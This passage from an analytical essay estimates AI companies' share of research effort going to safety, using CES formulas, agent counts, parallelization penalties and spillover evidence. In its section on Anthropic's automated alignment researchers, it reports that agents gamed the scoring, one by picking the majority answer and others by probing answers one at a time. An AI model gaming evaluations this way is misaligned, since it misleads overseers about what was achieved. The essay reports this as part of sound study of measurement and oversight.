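*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, makes such an estimate for OpenAI. OpenAI spent \$700 million on salaries and \$1 billion on research compute in 2024, which gives compute a weight of 59%. Counting only research staff, and including their equity and a broader set of research costs, raises the weight to about 75%. The invented company's safety share, calculated as a weighted geometric mean, is 1.9% with the first weight and 1.5% with the second.

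Research elsewhere in the economy depends far more on people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for around 70% of R&D spending in US National Science Foundation figures. That weight would put the safety share at 3.1%, slightly more than the equal-weight sum. The weights can therefore matter as much as the formula, and a company that used weights from ordinary R&D would double its figure.

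Spending weights can also be used to compare growth. Suppose safety staff grow by 20% in a year and safety compute by 50%, while capabilities staff and compute both grow by 40%. With a weight of two thirds on compute, safety's effective input grows by about 39%, nearly matching the 40% for capabilities. Headcount alone would show safety growing half as fast as capabilities.

Safety's share of research spending already combines the inputs by adding them up at their prices. With OpenAI's 2024 split between salaries and compute, 5% of the people and 1% of the compute would make up 2.6% of the spending. Treating that share of spending as a share of effort assumes that people and compute can replace each other at market prices.

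### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

The general formula behind all three cases is the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function:

$$E = \left(w L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-w) K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $w$ is the weight on people, and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. A very large $\sigma$ gives the sum, a $\sigma$ of 1 gives the geometric mean, and a $\sigma$ close to 0 gives the minimum. Economists call the inputs substitutes when $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

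The main attempt to estimate $\sigma$ for AI research comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected staff numbers, wages, compute and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their method relies on how companies react to prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company that can replace people with compute will buy much more of it per person, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportion will hardly change its mix. In symbols,

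$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{L}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{price of compute}}\right) + \text{constant}$$

so $\sigma$ is the slope of a line through the data.

The slope was 2.58, which means people and compute are strong substitutes. If wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies would use about six times as much compute per person.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which the second input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. They reasoned that a researcher who needed a few chips to test an idea on a small model in 2016 may need thousands to test one on a model of today's size. In this version, they estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which the two inputs must be used in fixed proportions.

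Wages fell as a share of the companies' spending over the decade, and the two versions lead to opposite explanations. Measured per calculation, compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies seem to have responded by buying more of it. Measured per frontier-sized experiment, compute became more expensive relative to staff because the models grew so much, and the companies seem to have kept paying for experiments that they could not replace with people.

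At the invented company, a $\sigma$ of 2.58 with equal weights gives a safety share of 2.7%, and a $\sigma$ of zero gives 1.0%.

One statistical result supports the version with experiments. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of the largest training runs shouldn't change the slope, but the slope changed completely. However, the data for that version are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that *The Information*, a technology news site, had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Dividing research compute by training compute then gives the same number of experiments for every company in every year. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot.

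Even the ratio for 2024 is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development compute that year on experiments and only 10% on final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. Different definitions of an experiment probably explain much of this gap. The size of the ratio does not affect $\sigma$ if the ratio is constant, but there is little evidence on whether it changed.

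Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and prices, and describe the results as qualitatively similar. That is a little generous for the raw-compute version, where calculating the price of compute another way lowers $\sigma$ from 2.58 to 0.89. This changes the result from substitutes to complements, though 0.89 is too close to 1 to be sure. In the experiments version, $\sigma$ stays near or below zero throughout.

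Ho and Whitfill doubt that better statistics on such data would settle much. Figures for staff and compute at a few companies leave out what those companies learn from others. For example, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses residual connections, which owed a lot to work on computer vision. Researchers also have to guess how much compute universities used. And most models of AI research assume that more workers bring more progress, although one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Ho and Whitfill think we would now learn more from experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. One reader of their essay questioned whether this was feasible, and they concede that tests at frontier scale would need as much compute as a frontier training run.

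The other evidence mostly suggests that research labour and compute are complements. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers at leading AI companies considered a scenario in which AI increased the labour available for research 900-fold, and expected compute for experiments to limit progress. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. On the other hand, compute per researcher has risen enormously. If researchers needed raw compute in strictly fixed proportion, most of those chips would have stood idle, and they didn't. This is weaker evidence against a fixed proportion between researchers and frontier-sized experiments, because the experiments grew as well.

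All of this evidence is about capabilities research or whole companies. Safety research may well need a different mix of people and compute, because some of it needs very little compute. If each unit of compute could support 50 safety researchers but only ten capabilities researchers, the company's 50 safety researchers would have exactly the compute they needed, and even the minimum would give a share of 5%.

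### A survey that companies could run

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates inconclusive. They suggest randomly varying how much labour and compute teams get, possibly using AI labour instead of people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

The answers would clearly show that a team needs fixed proportions if managers said that doubling either input alone would achieve nothing but doubling both would double progress. The sum and the geometric mean would be much harder to tell apart. For a team with equal amounts of both inputs and equal weights, doubling one input raises effective input by 50% under the sum and 41% under the geometric mean, and no manager can guess that precisely. Asking about ten times as much of one input would separate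 them better, because effective input would rise to 5.5 times its original level under the sum and 3.2 times under the geometric mean, but managers have no experience of such a large increase. A company that ran the survey should ask safety managers separately, since the answers for capabilities teams may not apply to safety teams.

### Adding agents to the formula

Agents do the work of researchers but run on compute, so it is easy to count them twice. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the compute that runs automated researchers from the compute for experiments and training. Similarly, a count that includes agents as researcher-equivalents under labour must exclude the compute they run on from the compute total.

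The invented company has 60 researcher-equivalents on safety and 1,440 on capabilities, counting its 10,000 agents. With 1% of the experimental compute still going to safety, the combined share is 2.8% under the sum, 2.0% under the geometric mean and 1.0% under the minimum. Moving agents to safety helps only as far as labour can substitute for compute. If the company gave safety ten times its original labour but no extra compute for experiments, safety's effective input would grow 8.5-fold under the sum, 3.2-fold under the geometric mean and not at all under the minimum.

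Adding agents to people also assumes that enough agents can replace any researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In his model, agents can do only some research tasks, and the tasks are complements. People then limit a team's research however many agents it has:

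$$E_{\text{max}} = L\,(1-\alpha)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

Here $L$ is the number of people, $\alpha$ is the share of tasks that agents can do, and $\sigma$ measures how easily one task makes up for another. Tadepalli sets $\sigma$ at 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model of automation, with a range from 0 to 0.83. If agents can do half of the tasks, an unlimited number of them multiplies a team's research effort by at most 5.9. This limit is 2 if $\sigma$ is 0 and about 59 if $\sigma$ is 0.83. The 5.9 figure is not a measurement, because the values of $\sigma$ come largely from studies of labour and capital across whole economies.

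The limit could greatly affect the safety share. Suppose agents can do 80% of capabilities tasks but only half of safety tasks, perhaps because safety results are harder to check. With unlimited agents and a $\sigma$ of 0.61, capabilities effort could rise 62-fold and safety effort only 5.9-fold. With 5% of the people, safety would then have only 0.5% of the effective labour. The rule that a combined share lies between the separate shares no longer applies, because the two sides now follow different formulas.

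The spending weights are also hard to extend to agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of any company's research budget goes to inference. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but that share could still be small if it started near zero. Weights that ignored agents may have been acceptable in 2024 but are probably out of date now.

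### The penalty for working in parallel

The formulas so far assume that a team with twice as much of everything gets twice as much done. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains why research may not work that way. A second copy of a factory makes as many goods as the first, but a second research team may repeat the first team's work, and making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing.

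Agents also duplicate each other's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents shared notes while they rewrote a software library. Two of them started from the same version, chose the same next step and submitted nearly identical changes two minutes apart, with exactly the same score. Both agents noticed the overlap afterwards, but it happened again.

A common way to include this effect is to raise the size of the team to a power below one:

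$$\text{output} \propto N^{\lambda}, \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1$$

where $N$ is the number of researchers or agents at work at the same time. At a power of 1 there is no penalty. At 0.5, ten times the agents give only 3.2 times the output. (Ideas also tend to get harder to find over time, but that is a separate effect.)

The penalty changes comparisons between large and small teams dramatically. The company's safety team is one nineteenth the size of its capabilities team:

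| Power $\lambda$ | Output from ten times the agents | Safety output as a percentage of capabilities output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 5% |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 11% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 23% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 31% |

The small team gains because its members get in each other's way less. At a power of 0.5, one more person adds over four times as much to the safety team's output as to the capabilities team's. Moving 50 people from capabilities to safety would raise safety output by 41% and lower capabilities output by less than 3%.

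Nobody has measured $\lambda$ well for AI research. Whitfill and Wu leave it for later work, and Tadepalli can't separate it from other parts of his model with the data he has. Ho and Whitfill mention that some earlier estimates were above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. They consider this unrealistic and attribute it to poor data.

Experiments with automated researchers show the effect but don't measure its size. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories working in parallel cost \$279.60 in total and produced 40 papers each, while a single laboratory that produced 40 papers cost \$92.00. The three laboratories reached higher accuracy sooner, but sometimes ran similar experiments without knowing of each other's results. Three laboratories should cost about three times as much as one, so the higher cost alone is not evidence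 of a penalty. Measuring a penalty would also require knowing how much more the three discovered.

Better coordination can reduce the penalty. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared ways of organising agents that try to make small programs run faster on AI chips. Agents that shared results and had specialised roles produced programs that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those from agents working independently. In all seven comparisons, agents that shared results did better with specialised roles than without them. If a company organises its capabilities agents well but leaves its safety agents to work independently, the small team would lose some of its advantage.

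That advantage disappears if the large team is really several teams the size of the small one. Suppose the 950 capabilities researchers work on 19 separate problems, with 50 people on each. If a group of 50 produces the same amount on any problem, the 50-person safety team produces one nineteenth as much as capabilities, or about 5% again, whatever power is used. The penalty applies to people who might duplicate each other's work, so an analyst who uses it has to say which people those are. The result also depends on how many problems the safety researchers work on.

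A team can also be too small to benefit. If answering a safety question requires an experiment the size of a frontier training run, and the team can't afford one, its output on that question is zero. The same is true if the work needs a specialist the team doesn't have.

At the other extreme, the power formula has no upper limit, so it implies that enough agents could make any amount of progress in five minutes. But researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. For very large numbers of agents, the formula therefore probably overstates the larger side's output and understates the smaller side's relative output.

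### What to report

The separate shares belong at the top of any report, because they are the only figures in it that don't depend on a formula. Chan and colleagues likewise recommend using several metrics together, since each can compensate for weaknesses in the others. Below the separate shares come the combined share under each assumption and the range. For the invented company without agents, the separate shares are 5% of researchers and 1% of experimental compute, and the combined figures are:

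| How people and compute combine | No parallel penalty | Power of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.0% | 15.0% |
| Geometric mean | 2.3% | 13.2% |
| Minimum | 1.0% | 9.3% |

The choice of column changes the result far more than the choice of row. A company could raise its safety share from 2.3% to 13.2% by adopting a power that nobody has measured, without reassigning any researchers or chips. The right-hand column is also closer to a guess about output than to a count of input. The headline range should therefore be 1% to 3%, with the penalised figures in a separate column next to the power used. The report should also give the units and weights so that readers can substitute their own.

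A company with agents should list safety's share of them separately as well, along with the conversion rate, before adding them to labour.

The assumptions should stay the same from year to year, because they can determine whether the share seems to rise or fall. If the company raised safety's share of researchers from 5% to 6% but cut safety's share of compute from 1% to 0.5%, the combined share would rise from 3.0% to 3.3% under the sum. It would fall from 2.3% to 1.8% under the geometric mean, and from 1.0% to 0.5% under the minimum. A company that published only the sum could therefore report an increase when the other two formulas would show a substantial cut.

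## Judging what the inputs say about results

Suppose a company reports that safety gets 2% of its research effort, and a critic concludes that safety there is falling behind capabilities. The critic may well be right. But the 2% describes how the company divided its inputs in one year, while "falling behind" describes how results change over several. A simple ratio shows what the critic has to fill in:

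$$\text{coverage} = \frac{p_S \times S}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the safety input, $p_S$ is the research productivity of safety work (its output per unit of input), and $N$ is the amount of safety output that the company's systems need. Safety falls behind when coverage drops. Counting inputs gives only $S$, so the critic has to assume five things:

1. A unit of safety input achieves about as much as a unit of capabilities input.
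2. Safety researchers work on the problems that matter.
3. Results follow soon after the work.
4. Neither kind of work does much for the other.
5. The need for safety work grows in step with capabilities effort.

All five are open to doubt, but the doubts don't all favour the company. Some would leave safety worse off than its share suggests.

### Research gets harder as fields grow

Researchers in many fields achieve less per head as their numbers rise. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with its results in several industries. They define research productivity as

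$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate of the thing researchers improve}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

Their best-known case is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971. In the 2017 working paper behind the article, Bloom and colleagues added up the relevant research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided the total by the wage of a highly skilled worker to get the effective number of researchers. By 2014 this number was 18 times its 1971 level, but chips were improving at the same rate. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

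Research to improve corn seed grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while its productivity fell by a factor of 52. The productivity of cotton research rose slightly if work on crop protection is included, but research productivity fell in more than 85% of the firms in the sample.

If capabilities research behaves like chip research, a company that quadruples its capabilities staff gets less than four times the progress. Safety research may also be getting harder, or it may be young enough to have easy discoveries left. Nobody can calculate a comparable trend for safety, because it has no measure of progress like the number of transistors on a chip.

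Even with such a measure, the trend can depend on the unit. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that Bloom and colleagues count each doubling as the same amount of output. By 2014 chips had been through about 21 doublings, so one more doubling added about two million times as many transistors as the first. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity has risen more than 100,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues have good reason to use growth rates, since economists want to explain growth, but someone interested in the number of transistors added would reach the opposite conclusion from the same records.

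The estimate also depends on which firms are counted. Weighting each firm's research by its share of patents in semiconductors reduces the fall in productivity from a factor of 18 to 8, while counting only Intel raises it to 347. Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so counting only today's famous firms would greatly exaggerate how much the effort had grown. A count of AI safety organisations that leaves out those that have closed has the same bias.

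Researchers also contribute unevenly, which average productivity doesn't show. As a rough estimate from the authorship rule that fitted the Alignment Forum, the 14% of authors who wrote three or more posts produced 38% of the total, assuming nobody wrote more than ten. Authors may differ more in the importance of their work than in the number of posts they write.

A small team's headcount is a poor guide to its results when some members produce far more than others. If one member of a 20-person safety team produces as much as the other 19 combined, the team loses 5% of its headcount but half its output when she leaves. A capabilities team of 950 probably has many highly productive people, so losing one would reduce its output by a much smaller share.

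### When activity rises faster than results

AI tools widen the gap between activity and results. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work without supervision.

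| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Projects they worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. In four large app stores, the number of new apps generally increased, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users need longer to find them.

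They attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still need people, such as reviewing code. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which makes the two strong complements. In the CES formula with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.25 means that unlimited code would raise the output of a stage by at most 26% if human effort stayed the same. (The equal weights are an assumption.)

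Safety may lose a larger proportion of its gains at the review stage than capabilities, which would skew the comparison between them. A capabilities team can often check an agent's change by running a benchmark, while a claim that a model has no hidden goals needs careful human review. The same number of agents would then add less to safety than to capabilities. This argument is an analogy from ordinary software, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply to other fields.

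In a smaller study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference submissions. Both questions were close to safety research. One, from researchers at the British AI Security Institute, was about how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model is given data unlike its training data.

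The agents had six days, \$3,000 of model use and access to rented chips. They did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that crashed. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' two papers as if for a conference and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main problem was judgement. They started with sensible ideas, then dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents also left more than half of their \$3,000 for inference unspent, so a count based on budgets would have been more than double the effort that took place.

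Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with another company's model and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, which may do better. For now, the result is a good reason not to treat agent-hours as equivalent to researcher-hours when the work is open-ended.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

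Agents do far better when a computer can score their results. The clearest example in safety research is an experiment that Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* and Anthropic summarises in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The agents had to find ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one, as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

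The score was the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{student's score with correct answers} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

The score is 0 if the strong student does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat tasks and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for five days, or about 800 agent-hours, and recovered 97%. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, and they shared results and code. The agents cost about \$18,000, including model use and training.

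If the two people worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours. At \$150 an hour, their labour would have cost \$16,800, so the agents achieved a far higher score for about the same money. But the comparison isn't even, because the people only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and keep the luckiest runs, so the 97% is probably somewhat too high.

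The best method also worked fairly well on other tasks. It recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding results worse.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it recovered 78% of the gap on the original tasks, well below the best. If their account is right, the trial provides little evidence about whether the best method would work in production. They also suspect that their simple way of applying the method explains the small gain.

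The agents cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct and had the student choose it, bypassing the teacher. Others worked out the correct answers by changing one submitted answer at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified these entries, but people had to find them first, and a count of agents omits that labour.

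A follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered a wider range of problems. Agents worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 trained a small model and tried to raise its scores on several safety tests. A separate check rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

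For all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also held when the researchers applied selected methods to larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. Whether methods generalised depended on the choice of tests, since agents that worked towards a single test didn't find a method that carried over.

As a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, every human idea either failed to improve safety or failed the check on general abilities, which again suggests that research output can be uneven even among experienced people. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not test and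 revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The August study also came closer to a production model. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent had worked to raise the model's score on that same audit, so 65% may be an overestimate. Even so, the result is much better than the half-point gain in April.

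These experiments undermine the assumption of comparable productivity, but they don't show whether safety or capabilities research gains more from agents. Agents can make safety research more productive when there is a reliable score to optimize. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many alignment research tasks have no such score. Researchers can't measure alignment directly, so they study stand-ins such as honesty tests. An agent that misinterprets a result could introduce errors that nobody notices. Anthropic also says that alignment research often involves vaguer problems than capabilities research. If so, the same agents would probably speed up capabilities research more.

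### Effort in the wrong places

The ten problems in the August study already had public tests, so agents could work on them. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no tests because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. Others may appear only when an agent works for days. A company could therefore double its safety input and make no progress on the failure that matters most.

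More agents don't automatically broaden the search either. Of the methods agents proposed for sycophancy, 98% used the same basic technique, and 95% did for power-seeking. In both cases, the agents followed the dominant approach in the published literature. Human effort is concentrated too, with a few topics accounting for most safety papers at the main conferences.

Capabilities researchers also pursue bad ideas, so the critic's comparison fails only if one side wastes a larger share of its effort than the other. Safety probably does, because a capabilities team soon learns whether a model writes better code, while a team working to prevent a rare catastrophe may never learn whether it chose the right problem. Suppose half of capabilities work is useful but only a quarter of safety work is. If safety researchers made up 2% of the total, they would do about 1% of the useful work. This argument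 rests on incentives rather than measurements, but it suggests that even a small safety share of researchers may overstate safety's share of useful work.

### Time lags

A delay matters when it differs between the two kinds of work. Suppose capabilities research takes a year to affect a company's products and safety research takes three. If both inputs grow by 35% a year, today's products reflect a smaller and older safety effort:

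$$\frac{1}{49} \times \frac{1}{1.35^{2}} \approx \frac{1}{89}$$

If safety's share of staff were 2%, its share of the research that has reached the products would be about 1.1%. If safety researchers instead solved problems years before anyone needed the answers, the current staff share would understate how well prepared the company was.

Little evidence exists on how long either delay is. Anthropic's experiments went from small models in April to an early version of a frontier model in August, so some safety research can move quickly. But those were trials on well-defined problems, and basic research on supervising very capable systems may take years to become useful, or may never do so.

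### Safety results that follow general ability

If capabilities work also makes models safer, a company can get safer models without putting much into safety work. Even a weak effect could matter because capabilities input is so large. Suppose a company puts 2 units of input into safety and 98 into capabilities, and each unit of capabilities work improves safety a tenth as much as a unit of safety work. The capabilities work would then improve safety as much as 9.8 units of safety work, almost five times the company's actual safety input. If each unit improved safety only a hundredth as much, the capabilities work would still contribute nearly half as much as the safety work.

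In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether safety scores simply follow general ability. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the results on a set of ordinary benchmarks into one capabilities score. Then they checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capabilities score. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and a negative one would mean that more capable models tended to score worse on safety.

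| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common false beliefs | 81% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervision | 78% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Power-seeking and harm in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

Capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of about 68% with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA behaved much like capabilities benchmarks. A company could train a larger model and report its higher scores on these two as safety progress. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, whether or not it is intentional. The negative correlations are more worrying because they suggest that some behaviour got worse as models became more capable.

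Those models are now old, but later tests of behaviour also give little reason to expect models to become safer just by becoming more capable. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports only a weak link between a model's general ability and its tendency to make dangerous choices. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares nine pairs of older and newer models on the same 40 scenarios. Five of the newer models behaved better than their predecessors and four behaved worse, including those in the GPT and Grok families.

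*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how well models handle human rights in everyday situations, similarly compares recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Newer Gemini models gained about 0.6 points on capability and at most 0.11 on avoiding harm.

The critic's assumption of little spillover therefore looks reasonable for models' behavior but poor for their moral knowledge. None of these studies measures spillover directly. More capable models often come from companies with larger safety teams, so even a high correlation could partly reflect safety work.

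Better safety scores may not mean much either. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that three safety benchmarks for agents ranked the same 18 models differently. On one of the three, R-Judge, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have outscored five of 21 real models. A company that wants to show a small safety team achieves a lot should therefore say which behaviour improved and check that the improvement isn't just a side effect of a stronger model.

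Spillover can also go from safety to capabilities. Safety work such as training on human feedback may speed up capabilities, which would reduce the work's net benefit without changing the safety share.

### How fast the need grows

The assumption about need matters most, and has the least evidence behind it. Suppose the need for safety output grows as a power of capabilities effort:

$$N \propto C^{\beta}$$

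The need does not change as capabilities effort grows if $\beta$ is 0, and doubles when capabilities effort doubles if $\beta$ is 1. The table shows what happens if capabilities effort grows tenfold and safety effort fourfold, with the productivity of safety work unchanged.

| Power $\beta$ | Growth in need | Change in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4 times as high |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 1.3 times as high |
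| 1 | 10 times | 0.4 times as high |

The ratio of safety to capabilities falls by 60% in every row. Whether safety is falling behind depends on whether $\beta$ is above or below about 0.6, and nobody knows the value of $\beta$.

In the August study, methods that agents found on small models also worked on larger ones, so a company may not need to solve every problem again for each model. But Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures will take many long runs to observe and that tests will need replacing as models become too capable for them, so they think alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

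The history of chips suggests that capabilities effort is a poor measure of how much safety work is needed. Chip research grew 18-fold without speeding up progress. Suppose the same happened with capabilities research at a company that started with 10% of its researchers in safety and never added more safety researchers. Safety's share would fall to 0.6%, although capabilities would be advancing no faster. If the need for safety work depended only on the pace of that progress, it wouldn't have grown.

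The critic could still be right for either of two reasons. Safety research might get harder at the same rate, so that the company would need 18 times as many safety researchers just to keep up. Or the need for safety research might depend on how powerful the systems already are, and their power keeps rising even when progress is steady. Both seem quite likely, so there is no reason for complacency, but a falling share alone doesn't show that coverage is falling.

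### What a small share can still show

Someone who relies on input counts can reply that a hundredfold gap between capabilities and safety is informative even if a twofold gap isn't, because only very large errors could close it. If differences in productivity, choice of problems, delay and spillover each changed the comparison by a factor of two, all in the same direction, together they would change it by only a factor of 16.

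| Safety to capabilities, by input | If all four favour safety | If all four favour capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 8 to 1 | 1 to 32 |
| 1 to 16 (a safety share of about 6%) | 1 to 1 | 1 to 256 |
| 1 to 49 (2%) | 1 to 3 | 1 to 784 |
| 1 to 100 (1%) | 1 to 6 | 1 to 1,600 |

This reply works well against the claim that safety is getting as much done as capabilities. At a ratio of 1 to 100, safety would still be getting less done even if every error favoured it. But the factors of two are guesses, and a penalty for working in parallel could shrink a hundredfold gap to tenfold. The gap also has to be between the right quantities, since comparing a safety budget with data-centre construction can produce a hundredfold gap at almost any company.

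The reply is much weaker evidence that a company does too little safety work, because equal output may not be the right goal and the size of the gap doesn't show how much safety work is needed. A ratio of 1 to 100 is enough if making systems safe takes a hundredth as much work as making them capable, but far too low if it takes a tenth as much.

Almost no input means almost no output only in some cases. It holds for work that has a minimum size, such as a single large experiment, and a company with nobody to read its agents' records won't learn much from them. It also holds for a topic that nobody works on, unless a solution turns up by accident in another field.

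Low spending no longer implies little research. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about \$4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours use \$960 of model time, plus the cost of chips. That is a negligible part of any frontier company's budget, yet it was enough to find methods that beat 28 researchers' first ideas. A shortage of people limits output more than a shortage of money, because someone still has to choose the problem, build tests that agents can't cheat, and decide whether the results mean anything. A company with almost no safety budget might produce a useful result, but if it also had almost no safety staff, it would have trouble telling that the result was useful.

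Changes within one company are easier to interpret than differences between companies. If one company reports a safety share of 12% and another reports 6%, different definitions could explain the whole gap. If the same company goes from 12% to 6% in a year under the same definition, most of the unknowns stay roughly constant, so it has probably moved effort away from safety. Anyone who thinks that coverage rose anyway should be able to name what improved. A company's promises provide another baseline, as OpenAI's 20% pledge did for the compute that its Superalignment team received.

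Even this comparison weakens over time. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were, so its total research budget no longer measured the same kind of work. The jump in Anthropic's automation index over six months suggests that AI companies may change as much in far less time. Year-to-year comparisons are therefore safest when the company reports its agents separately and says how much of the work they did. These comparisons also apply only to that company, since safety researchers who leave may continue the same work elsewhere.

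## Setting targets and checking reports

People who want more safety work often ask companies to devote a certain share of their resources to it. The best-known request is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Insurance Journal (2023) reported on the first version that October and noted that its writers included a Nobel laureate and three Turing Award winners. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

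Scientists from China and the West made a similar request in October 2023, at the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. According to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the meeting. All four also co-wrote the *Science* paper, so the two requests aren't independent support for the one-third figure.

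### What a third would mean

The call is for a share of research funding only. It defines the research to be funded broadly, including interpretability, honesty and tests for dangerous abilities, but also work to reduce bias and to defend society against attacks that use AI. A company with 2% of its researchers on a narrow list of alignment teams could be much closer to a third under this definition.

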